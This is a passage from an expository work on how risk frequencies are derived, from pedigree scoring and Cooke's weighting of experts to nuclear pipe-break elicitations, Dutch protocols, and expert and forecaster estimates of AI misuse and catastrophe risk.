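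Funtowicz and Ravetz (1990), in *The NUSAP Categories*, set out a fuller notation. NUSAP stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The first three are the ordinary parts of a measurement with its margin of error. The assessment is a short verdict on the figure, such as "cautious" or "optimistic". The pedigree is a set of scores for how the figure was produced.

PBL, the Dutch government's environmental assessment agency, describes scoring a pedigree with a table that has a row for each score from 0 (weak) to 4 (strong) and a column for each criterion. A short description in each cell makes the assessor's choice less arbitrary. Tables for emission data typically have four criteria: how closely the figure matches the quantity wanted, how much direct observation supports it, how sound the method was, and whether anyone has checked the result independently.

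Here is how the Dutch and British vessel frequencies might look in this notation. The scores are illustrative, and another assessor's could easily differ by a point.

| | Dutch default | HSE's usual value |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral and unit | 1 cpm | 2 cpm |
| Spread | 0.63 to 46 cpm (COVO study) | 2 to 6 cpm |
| Assessment | Near the bottom of its range | At the bottom of its range |
| Match to the quantity | 2: steam vessels stand in for storage tanks | 2: the same |
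| Direct observation | 1: a count, then a large adjustment | 1: the same |
| Method | 0: no reason given for dividing by ten | 1: reasons partly recorded |
| Independent check | 1: a fault tree by the same analysts | 2: a trade survey of LPG tanks |

A handbook reader choosing between 1 and 2 cpm would see two similar numbers. The notation would also show that both are weakly supported and that HSE's spread is probably too narrow for its pedigree.

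*The NUSAP Categories* came out nine years before the Purple Book, but later work based on it has mostly dealt with environmental models. *Towards a Synthesis*, which reports three case studies, explains that NUSAP is used because calculating how errors in the inputs affect the result covers only part of the uncertainty. Van Der Sluijs, Craye and colleagues (2005), in *Combining Quantitative and Qualitative Measures of Uncertainty in Model‐Based Environmental Assessment*, tried the notation on four cases, from simple calculation schemes to complex models, and found it workable for the models' assumptions as well as their inputs. They plot each input on a diagram by how strongly it affects the result and how good its pedigree is. The inputs to worry about have a strong effect and a weak pedigree. In the propane example, the burst frequency would be one of these, while the wind records would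 not.

Pedigree scores are also expert judgements, as PBL acknowledges. Their advantage is that a reader who disagrees with the 0 for method can dispute that specific cell. The scores cannot produce a better frequency, so an analyst without a usable count has to ask experts for one.

### Testing the experts

Dutch risk analysts have had written guidance on consulting experts since the 1990s. The 1997 edition of the Red Book, by Schüller and colleagues, has a section on expert opinion that covers biases, interviewing experts and combining their answers. Uijt de Haag and Ale sat on the committee that supervised that edition. Two years later, their Purple Book labelled some frequencies "expert judgement" without further explanation.

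The best-known formal procedure is Cooke's classical model, developed at Delft. Gooijer and colleagues report that analysts had applied it to dozens of subjects by 2012, including how gas clouds spread and what doses kill people. To test the experts before relying on their judgement, the analyst adds questions whose answers the analyst knows and the experts do not.

For every question the expert gives three numbers: a value with a 5 per cent chance that the truth lies below it, a median, and a value with a 95 per cent chance that the truth lies below it. These divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert judges uncertainty well, the true answers should fall into the intervals in shares p of 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent. The analyst compares these with the actual shares s over N test questions:

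**D = sum over the four intervals of s × ln(s ÷ p)**

**calibration = probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2 × N × D**

An interval that contains no true answers adds nothing to D. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Calibration alone would reward vagueness, because experts who give enormous ranges rarely miss by much. The second score therefore measures how far an expert narrows things down. The analyst takes the range that covers everyone's answers (and the true answer, where known), adds a tenth of its width at each end, and calls the limits L and U. If w is the width of each of the expert's four intervals within that range, then

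**information = ln(U − L) + sum over the four intervals of p × ln(p ÷ w)**

For quantities that vary by factors of ten, such as failure rates, the analyst uses the logarithms of the values. An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score, or zero if the calibration score falls below a chosen cut-off. In the long run, experts maximise their expected weight by stating what they believe.

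Suppose three experts answer ten test questions and then estimate the burst rate of a tank. The cut-off is 0.05. For simplicity, the information score comes from the tank question alone. In a real study, the analyst would average it over the test questions.

| Expert | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Burst rate: 5%, median, 95% (cpm) | Information | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
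| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.3, 3, 30 | 0.29 | 96% |
| B | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 0.5, 1, 2 | 1.31 | 0 |
| C | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.1, 3, 100 | 0.02 | 4% |

Expert B gave the most precise estimate, but six of the ten true answers fell outside B's ranges, when only one should have. B therefore gets no weight. All the true answers fell within Expert C's ranges, but C's answer for the tank covers nearly the whole range, so it adds almost nothing. The combined distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

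| Combination | 5% (cpm) | Median (cpm) | 95% (cpm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three with equal weight | 0.14 | 1.4 | 64 |
| Cooke's weights | 0.25 | 3 | 37 |

Testing the experts doubles the median here, because the one who confidently said 1 cpm judged uncertainty poorly. Without the test, a panel might well have deferred to that person. The two inspectors behind HSE's chlorine figure took no such test, so nobody knows which expert, A or B, each of them resembled.

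### What a test can miss

Ten questions are too few to test an expert well. An expert whose ranges miss three of the true answers, one below the range and two above, still scores 0.31 and keeps a good share of the weight, although ranges meant to contain nine in ten true answers would be poor if they contained only seven in ten in the long run.

A more serious doubt is whether the test measures the right skill. The analyst can only ask about things that someone has counted, such as gas pipeline ruptures in the Netherlands or spills in Rotterdam harbour. Estimating these well requires familiarity with ordinary failures, whereas to estimate how often a sound tank bursts, an expert must judge causes that may never have been observed. An expert could be good at one and bad at the other. The problem is worse for unprecedented events, such as a catastrophe caused by AI. Still, experts who give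 ranges that are too narrow for common events probably do the same for rare ones. The test detects that habit, but it is weaker evidence of whether an expert's median for a rare event is right.

The test also does little about the problem of experts learning from the same sources. If all three had based their burst rates on the Purple Book, their medians would cluster around 1 cpm and the combined result would look like three independent judgements agreeing. Good scores on questions about pipelines would not reveal this. The remedy is to ask each expert for reasons and sources as well as numbers, and to publish all of these with the result.

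### Twelve experts on reactor pipes

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ran one of the most thorough expert elicitations of failure frequencies. US rules required emergency cooling to cope with a sudden, complete break of the largest pipe in the reactor's cooling circuit. Engineers thought such a break extremely unlikely, and the NRC wanted to know whether a smaller one would be a more sensible basis for design.

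For the first systematic study of piping failures in the nuclear industry, completed in 1975, analysts had fewer than 200 years of reactor service to draw on. According to the NRC, they based the frequencies mainly on data from oil and gas transmission pipelines, adjusted for length. By the 2000s there was much more reactor experience, but still no large break to count, and models of how cracks grow were too uncertain to be used alone to estimate how often large breaks happen.

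The NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008) describes how its staff rehearsed with a panel of their own colleagues, then recruited twelve specialists from a reactor manufacturer, a power company, consultancies, research laboratories, and safety organisations in Sweden and Germany. The specialists met to agree on how to break the problem into parts, and practised stating subjective probabilities.

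A few members then worked out frequencies for some well-defined reference cases, using operating records and crack models. The others said how much more or less likely a given pipe was to fail than a reference case, so they did not have to estimate a rate from scratch. For each comparison they gave a middle value, an upper bound they thought had a 5 per cent chance of being too low, and a lower bound they thought had a 5 per cent chance of being too high. They also had to explain each answer.

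Interviewers, including an elicitation specialist, spent a day with each panellist. The panellists could then revise their answers, compare them at a final meeting and revise them again. Staff calculated a separate set of frequencies for each panellist, then combined the sets.

These are the combined results for pressurised water reactors after about 25 years of operation, converted to chances per million reactor-years.

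| Breaks at least this wide (inches) | 5% (cpm) | Median (cpm) | Mean (cpm) | 95% (cpm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 690 | 3,900 | 7,300 | 23,000 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 3.4 | 16 | 61 |
| 7 | 0.014 | 0.31 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| 14 | 0.00041 | 0.012 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| 31 | 0.000035 | 0.0012 | 0.029 | 0.081 |

The 95 per cent value is 33 times the 5 per cent value for the smallest breaks and about 2,300 times for the largest. As one would hope, the panel was more uncertain about breaks further removed from anything that had happened, a difference that tables of default values do not show.

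The panel's estimates can be checked against operating records only for the smallest breaks. In boiling water reactors, the other main American type, the recorded frequency was 550 cpm and the panel's mean was 650. In pressurised water reactors, the recorded frequency was 3,600 and the panel's mean was 7,300. Most of the recorded events there were ruptured steam generator tubes, for which the two figures were close (3,200 and 3,700). For everything else, the panel's figure was almost five times the recorded one, because the panellists expected more cracking from a corrosion problem in reactor water. The agreement on tubes is only limited reassurance, since many panellists had started from reference cases based on the same operating records.

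Those shared reference cases are the main weakness of the design. They made the answers comparable and let panellists judge ratios, which is easier than judging tiny probabilities. But an error in a reference case could affect several panellists' estimates at once, and the spread between the panellists would not show it.

The staff wrote that experts' tendency to be overconfident is well established. They had no test scores to correct for it, so they widened the ranges only of panellists whose ranges were unusually narrow. Widening everyone's would have raised the upper estimates by more than they thought they could justify. This is a reasonable compromise, but a panellist may give a narrow range because they know more, and Cooke's test would have given the staff evidence about which panellists needed correcting.

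### How the combining rule changed the answer

The panellists largely agreed on which pipes and causes mattered, but their numerical estimates differed widely. The staff drew confidence bounds to show this disagreement, and the upper bound was up to a thousand times the lower one. The staff then had to combine the individual estimates into one, and the NRC found that the choice of how to do this affected the results more than any other choice in the analysis.

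They used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the estimates. They also tried the arithmetic mean and a mixture, which averages the experts' whole probability distributions as Cooke's model does. Both alternatives gave significantly higher means and 95 per cent values.

For example, suppose four experts put a frequency at 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 cpm. The geometric mean is 0.03 cpm, and the arithmetic mean is 0.28 cpm, about nine times as high. The highest estimate accounts for nine tenths of the arithmetic mean, whereas all four have equal weight in the geometric mean.

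The right rule depends on why the experts disagree. If all four are making noisy guesses at the same quantity, a value in the middle is sensible, and one pessimist should not set the result. But they may hold different theories, for example about whether a kind of corrosion will spread to large pipes. If each theory has a one in four chance of being true, the expected frequency is 0.28 cpm, of which the 1 cpm estimate alone contributes 0.25. A regulator who cares about the expected number of accidents should use this higher figure. One absurdly low estimate can also pull the geometric mean down a long way.

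The staff preferred the geometric mean because it came close to the panel's median opinion and because the results mostly fitted operating experience and earlier studies. The fit with experience supports the choice well for small breaks but gives little support for the largest ones, where the choice matters most and there is no experience to compare with.

They declined to recommend one set of frequencies for every purpose and told users to consider what they needed the figures for. When the staff chose a new break size for a proposed rule, they considered the full range of results under different assumptions. This partly answers the complaint that decision-makers will extract a single number whatever the experts say. It works when the regulator sets one rule after long study, but analysts who model the risk of individual reactors need a frequency to put into the program, and they have derived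 different ones from the same published tables.

### Rounding to powers of ten

The NRC's table gives the median for the largest breaks as 0.0012 cpm, using two significant digits for a figure that could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Engineers in the process industries often avoid this false precision by using only powers of ten. In layers-of-protection analysis, they start with the yearly frequency of something going wrong and multiply it by the chance that each independent safeguard fails.

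Suppose the level control on a storage tank fails about once in ten years. An operator who hears the alarm fails to act one time in ten, and a separate automatic shut-off fails one time in a hundred. The tank then overflows 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or 100 cpm. To meet a target of 10 cpm, the company needs another safeguard that works at least nine times in ten.

A value rounded to the nearest power of ten can be off by a factor of about 3.2 either way. With three such values, the result could lie anywhere from 3 to 3,200 cpm if all the errors went in the same direction, though they usually partly cancel. Nobody would mistake "0.1" for a precise measurement. The method is also quick enough for a team to use on hundreds of possible accidents.

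Rough frequencies work well for deciding whether to add a safeguard, because each safeguard changes the result by a factor of ten or more. They are poorly suited to setting a legal risk contour, which a tenfold change in frequency can move by hundreds of metres. Round numbers also do not show where they came from, and users can mistake them for data, as happened with the COVO study's figure of 1 cpm.

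### The Dutch rules for a new frequency

The protocol by Gooijer and colleagues, which RIVM published in 2012, sets out what anyone proposing a new Dutch failure frequency must do. They wrote it partly because attempts to trace the existing figures had largely failed.

The proposer must start with counts. The search should cover at least the last 30 years, beginning with the industry concerned and then widening to the Netherlands, Europe and beyond. The proposer may shorten this period if the data show a significant trend, but normally to no less than ten years. The proposer must justify leaving out any incident. If companies want to keep their data confidential, RIVM and an independent reviewer must still be able to see the data.

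If there are too few data, the proposer may borrow a frequency from similar equipment after comparing the two on function, design, maintenance, operating conditions, intensity of use and causes of failure. Gooijer tested this on the case already mentioned, in which analysts apply frequencies for buried transmission pipelines to above-ground gas pipes. The above-ground pipes have flanged joints instead of welds, and are at risk from vehicles and falling loads instead of diggers. Gooijer accepted the match, provided that analysts added collisions and falling loads separately, and assumed that construction standards took care of differences in vibration and corrosion, an assumption that readers can see and challenge.

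Expert judgement is the last resort, and Cooke's model is the preferred way of using it. The alternative is the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds until they approach agreement. Gooijer and colleagues warn that it can be hard to trace how a Delphi panel reached its figure. A proposer must try both methods before simply bringing a few specialists together and asking them, which had been the usual Dutch practice.

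Whichever method the proposer chooses, the chair must be independent and the report must describe each expert's experience. The proposer and the officials must agree that any test questions are relevant. If the experts cannot agree, the report must give the reasons and a range. These are minimum requirements, and in 2012 the detailed rules for using the methods had not yet been written.

Statistical uncertainty gets less firm treatment. The protocol shows how to calculate 50 and 95 per cent upper limits but leaves the ministry to choose between them, or to use the plain average. For a million tanker transfers, the options look like this:

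| Accidents counted | Plain average (per million) | 50% limit (per million) | 95% limit (per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 17 |

Wolting, who co-wrote the protocol, tested how the choice would affect rail transport. Dutch freight trains had run about 2.26 billion wagon-kilometres in ten years without a relevant release of a dangerous substance. For the most common type of tank wagon, the 95 per cent limit was 1.4 to 3 times the provisional frequency then under discussion, depending on the kind of track. The 50 per cent limit was 0.3 to 0.7 times that frequency. The same record could therefore justify raising or lowering the frequency, depending on which percentage officials chose.

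The limit also depends on how the accident is defined. The protocol gives the example of a million years of service with seven leaks, four medium releases and one rupture. Calculating the 95 per cent limit from the single rupture gives 4.7 cpm, while calculating it from all twelve releases and then assigning a twelfth of the result to ruptures gives 1.6 cpm. Dutch analysts had been using the first approach for fixed sites and pipelines and the second for transport.

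These choices are at least visible, so a later reader could redo the calculation with another limit. RIVM later began reporting a central estimate with a 95 per cent limit, which makes both this recalculation and Bayesian updating easier.

The protocol has one large gap. It lets a proposer borrow a frequency from the existing official tables "even if there is discussion or uncertainty" about its origin, and the 1 cpm for pressurised tanks is one such frequency. An analyst could compare a new kind of vessel with a storage tank on all six points, document every step, and end up with a fully referenced frequency that still depends on the COVO study's unexplained division by ten.

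## Where the numbers in AI risk estimates come from

Analysts who estimate the risks of artificial intelligence have no table of old frequencies to borrow from, and no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) relies on experts because there are so few data on past harm from AI. Most published figures therefore come from asking people to estimate either the probability of a disaster or the inputs to a model that calculates it. Some studies publish the answers, so a reader can trace their numbers much further than the Dutch 1 cpm.

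### From ten criminal gangs to $102 million

The non-profit SaferAI has built nine models of cyberattacks in which criminals or governments use AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the damage in each one by multiplying four quantities:

**yearly damage = number of groups × attacks per group per year × probability that an attack succeeds × damage per successful attack**

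They first estimate a baseline in which attackers get no real help from AI, then estimate how much AI would change each quantity. One model covers ransomware attacks on firms with about 75 to 250 employees. In it, a gang of about ten people breaks in through a flaw in the firm's software, steals its data, encrypts the originals and demands money.

Nobody has counted these gangs, so the researchers started from the number of affiliates (criminal groups that rent their ransomware from a larger service) and narrowed it down.

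| Step | Groups left | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Three big services with 150 affiliates each, five others with 50 | 700 | Assumption, guided by one service that had 193 |
| A third are skilled gangs of about ten | 200 | Assumption, rounded down from 233 |
| 40 per cent attack firms of this size | 80 | Judgement, guided by reports on victims |
| 40 per cent both steal and encrypt data | 32 | One published figure of 40.9 per cent |
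| 29 per cent get in through a software flaw | 10 | Survey of victims |

Each step is reasonable, but another analyst could easily have reached a different number. Other sources on the researchers' list found stolen data in 83 to 96 per cent of ransomware cases. The researchers chose 40 per cent because some of those thieves may not have encrypted anything. Using 83 per cent would give 19 gangs instead of ten. The 29 per cent is a share of break-ins, which may differ from the share of gangs that use software flaws, because one gang can break in by several methods. By choosing lower or higher shares at each step, the researchers got a range of 1 to 40 gangs.

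They estimated the number of attacks a ten-person gang attempts each year in three ways. The gang's working time allowed about 150, while records of past successes suggested 350 and the income needed to keep a gang motivated suggested 400. They settled on 200, giving most weight to working time. The 350 assumes that each member carries out three or four successful attacks a year, but most of the records behind it count victims per affiliate, which elsewhere in the model means the whole gang. If the records refer to gangs, they suggest about 35 attempts a year. The true figure may lie between 35 and 350, because many affiliates are only one or two people.

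The probability of success is the product of nine steps, from getting in (60 per cent) to encrypting the files (80 per cent), and comes to 6.4 per cent. The damage is about $0.8 million per successful attack, mostly the cost of recovery. The baseline is then

**10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year**

The total would be $10 million with one gang instead of ten, and $410 million with 40. If the figure of 35 attempts were right, ten gangs would do about $18 million of damage.

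The researchers checked part of this against reported ransom payments. Their ten gangs, about 100 people, would collect some $20 million a year. Scaled up to the 3,000 people they think work as affiliates, that makes $600 million, close to the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. This supports their combined estimates of the number of attacks, the success rate and the size of the ransoms. It gives no support to the figure of ten gangs, because twenty gangs with twice as many people would collect twice as much, and the scaled total would be the same.

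### Adding AI to the model

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues used two sets of computer security tasks on which developers test their models. They asked experts how each quantity would change if criminals had an AI that could solve a task of a given difficulty. Nine of the 43 security experts they approached agreed to take part. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and how confident they were that the true value lay in that range, then revised the answers after a discussion.

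The nine experts gave estimates only for the ransomware model described above, which alone required 50 from each of them. For the other eight risk models, the researchers prompted the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to give estimates as five different kinds of security expert. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

Five answers from one language model are not five independent opinions, just as five handbooks repeating 6.5 cpm are not five independent counts. On the ransomware model, where the researchers could compare simulated experts with human ones, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average. For quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of gangs, the simulated answers were up to 70 per cent lower. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more closely than the human experts did. At some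 levels of AI ability, the increase in total damage implied by the human experts' answers was more than ten times as large as that implied by the simulated ones.

With the best AI available in October 2025, the simulated experts' answers raised the most likely number of gangs from 10 to 12, with a range from 4 to 58. The researchers drew 100,000 random combinations of all the inputs from the experts' ranges and calculated the damage for each. The most likely total was $103,297,672.4354 a year, which is printed to a hundredth of a cent. The range runs from about $8.8 million to $1.7 billion, a difference of roughly 200 times. The decimals are computer output that nobody intended as a claim, and the researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. But the Dutch hose figure lost its warnings when it was copied, and the same could happen to these numbers.

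The figures of $102 million without AI and $103 million with it are different statistics, so their closeness doesn't show that AI hardly matters. The first multiplies the most likely value of each input, and the second is the peak of a simulated distribution. The researchers compare averages instead, and on that measure AI raised the damage in seven of the nine models.

In the other two, the calculated damage fell, and part of the reason is an artefact. For quantities such as the number of gangs, the researchers fit a curve whose average is

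**(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6**

For a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 40, the weighted average is 13.5. Suppose a simulated expert repeats the 10 to indicate that AI makes no difference, but gives a narrower range of 5 to 15. The weighted average is then 10, so the calculated risk falls by about a quarter even though the most likely value hasn't changed. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline.

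The human experts also made mistakes. One gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. All nine experts counted equally in the combined result. The researchers had no questions with known answers, which Cooke's method requires for scoring experts.

### Five experts and one test

SaferAI had first tried the method on a smaller scale. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely a criminal group was to succeed at one step of a cyberattack on a large American company, creating the malware. They told the experts that the chance without AI was 25 per cent, a figure from professional forecasters in another study that had not been published. The experts then saw five tasks of increasing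 difficulty from Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, and for each, estimated the chance of success with an AI that could solve it.

The researchers report 30 to 35 per cent with the AI models of the time and 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. These figures come from a small group of experts. The researchers invited 20, and 11 accepted. Of those 11, two could not come, two left halfway and two were excluded because they had misunderstood the question, which left five for the harder tasks.

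The five estimators worked in two groups, which reached different conclusions. For the fourth task, which took the fastest human team four hours to solve, the final estimates were 60, 55 and 60 per cent in one group and 33 per cent from both people in the other. The average is 48 per cent, which is not close to any of the five estimates.

The first group thought that many criminals have limited skills, so an AI that can solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. The second thought that making real malware is messy work involving many connected problems, so an AI that solves isolated puzzles would help little. The researchers recognise that testing the AI on more puzzles would not settle this. A trial that gave the AI to some people but not others, then compared how many succeeded, would come closer to settling it.

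The baseline probably mattered as much as the puzzles. Experts told that it was 10 per cent would presumably have given lower answers throughout. After discussion, the answers for the easiest task all lay between 25.5 and 30 per cent. One expert had lowered an estimate from 75 to 30 per cent, either to correct a misreading or to give way to the others, and the published answers don't show which.

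*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of this apparent exactness by using bands that each cover a wide range of probabilities. According to Murray and colleagues, the method multiplies the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it does, and the probability that the misuse causes harm. It also guides assessors in recording their reasoning. Assessors still have to judge all three probabilities, but readers are less likely to mistake a broad band for a measurement.

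### The chance of a human-caused epidemic

Several widely quoted figures concern AI and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record of predicting events. It asked how likely it is that humans will cause an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving problems with laboratory experiments.

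Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on their frequency, but the limit is loose. Assuming no such epidemic in the past 50 years, the formula for zero failures gives a 95 per cent upper limit of 6 per cent a year, which is compatible with both 0.3 and 1.5 per cent. The count of zero is also disputed, because some scientists think a laboratory accident started Covid-19. Counting Covid-19 would make one event in 50 years, or 2 per cent a year.

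The institute's chart shows a 95 per cent confidence interval for the median, which measures uncertainty about the middle of expert opinion. The interval narrows as more experts take part, even if they disagree as much as before, so it is a poor guide to how far apart they are. The institute did report the disagreement in a later survey. A quarter of the respondents put the chance of a similar outbreak in 2028 at 0.005 per cent or less, and a quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, 200 times as much. The median was again 0.3 per cent.

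Most of the first panel had expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If the panel's conditional forecast was right, the estimate should then have risen towards 1.5 per cent. But the institute's later survey, run after August 2025, again gave a median of 0.3 per cent. The two surveys had different respondents and slightly different questions, since the second also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. Even so, a fivefold rise should have been visible. Perhaps people asked to imagine one specific advance overstate how much it would change their estimates.

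Unusually, part of the later survey could be checked. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a trial by the non-profit Active Site, in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks needed to reconstruct a virus. One group had the internet, and the other also had several AI models. Before the results came in, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many people would complete all three main tasks.

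| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Of the 153 people in the two groups, about five succeeded without AI and four with it. Four successes are too few to measure a rate well, so the true rate with AI could be anywhere from about 2 to 12 per cent, which is still far below 27 per cent. The experts overestimated the help from AI by much more than chance can explain, and the virologists, who knew most about the work, were furthest off.

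The forecasters could then revise their estimates of the risk of an outbreak. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it alone and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Such a small change after a large surprise doesn't necessarily mean that the estimates depended little on evidence, because the question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and the skills of novices are only one route to either. The change was also consistent with the forecasters' earlier view that a trial showing a fivefold benefit from AI would raise the risk only from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. More worryingly, their estimates were much closer together the second time. They had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial, so the narrower range may partly reflect people moving towards the group.

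*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) combines judgements like these with historical cases in a simple model. If AI enabled another 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. Righetti translates this into 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Dividing 12,000 by the increase of 0.85 percentage points gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The estimate of 12,000 depends as much on that death toll as on the probability, and a reader who sees only the estimate cannot tell which one to question.

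### Panels on catastrophe

The broadest recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed repeatedly since 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 339 experts from industry, universities and policy (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The ninth survey (19 May to 10 June 2026) asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for a slow scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

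| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. The summary gives only medians for this question, without the number of respondents or the spread of their answers.

An earlier Forecasting Research Institute project brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. The arithmetic mean is 10 per cent and the geometric mean is 1.5 per cent. Neither average represents either group's view, and the choice between them changes the answer by a large factor, as it did with the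 American panel on reactor pipes.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks had 169 participants and 172 questions, 38 of which had known outcomes by mid-2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists had done about equally well overall, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one group. The 38 questions were about things like renewable energy and scores on AI tests, and doing well on those is limited evidence of good judgement about the end of humanity.

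LEAP's experts gave much higher probabilities for smaller disasters. The median expert saw a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters said 70 per cent and members of the public said 35 per cent. The experts thought that if such an event happens, there is a one in four chance it will come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 15 per cent chance of one by 2031.

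Another panel's answers are hard to reconcile with LEAP's 15 per cent. *Prioritizing Risks from AI* surveyed 272 experts on 24 types of AI risk in three rounds in late 2025. For 18 of the 24, the experts judged that a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, was more than 10 per cent likely if nothing changed. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent. It could be as low as 15 per cent only if the 18 nearly always occurred together.

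The two panels answered slightly different questions. The first question concerned a single event, while the second covered slower harms such as false information and the concentration of power, whose losses could build up over years. Still, the financial threshold was the same, and a gap between 15 and 85 per cent is too large to ignore. The format is one likely cause, because people who rate 24 risks one after another may not check whether their answers are consistent, and 10 per cent is a natural answer for a risk they take seriously.

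The wording of a question has already led to one correction at LEAP. A question in the first results was a metaprediction, which asks people to predict what other people will say. The blogger titotal explained the error this had caused in the reporting, and the institute revised both its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced it. A metaprediction and a direct question can produce very different numbers from the same belief. Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that something will happen, and that everybody will recognise it if it does. They should give 30 per cent as the probability, but if asked for their best guess at the share of the panel that will later report it, they should say roughly zero, because it probably won't happen. A reader who sees only the result cannot tell which question the panellist was answering.

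Some of LEAP's questions do start from a count. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and the median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. The institute reports that losses would be "roughly 52% higher" with rapid progress. The ratio is correct, but it compares two round guesses, so "about 50% higher" would be enough. For this question the institute also published part of the spread, and the experts gave a 25% chance that losses would be $93 billion or more in the rapid scenario.

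### Forecasts of how fast AI improves

LEAP's table gives no overall probability of catastrophe, because that depends on how likely each scenario is. If rapid progress had a 25 per cent chance and slow progress a 75 per cent chance, the risk by 2100 would be about 4 per cent. If those chances were reversed, it would be about 8 per cent. Forecasts of the speed of AI progress are therefore an input to risk estimates, even when they include no risk figure.

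The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when AI will reach the level of an "Automated Coder", meaning that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project says its original model used measurements by METR, an evaluation group, of how long a coding task AI can handle. METR bases these on counts of successes and failures on real tasks. Someone has to judge how long a task an AI must handle before it can replace engineers, because that can't be measured.

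The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months of new evidence. The next update shortened timelines only slightly, and the forecasters felt somewhat more confident in them because they had improved their model and gathered better evidence.

Forecasters should revise often when the evidence changes quickly, and the project publishes its reasons for doing so. The Dutch vessel frequency stayed the same for forty years, but that was not evidence of its accuracy. However, a risk estimate that used the project's original forecast would have been out of date after three months, so anyone quoting such an estimate should give its date as well as its range.

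### Ratings in words

AI developers mostly avoid numerical probabilities. Their safety frameworks usually set thresholds for what a model can do, and prescribe safeguards once tests show that the model has reached one. Murray and colleagues give the example of the scorecard that OpenAI published with its o1 model, which rated o1 as riskier than its predecessor but did not translate the test results into a probability of harm. Anthropic judged in 2026 that there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their makers did not intend.

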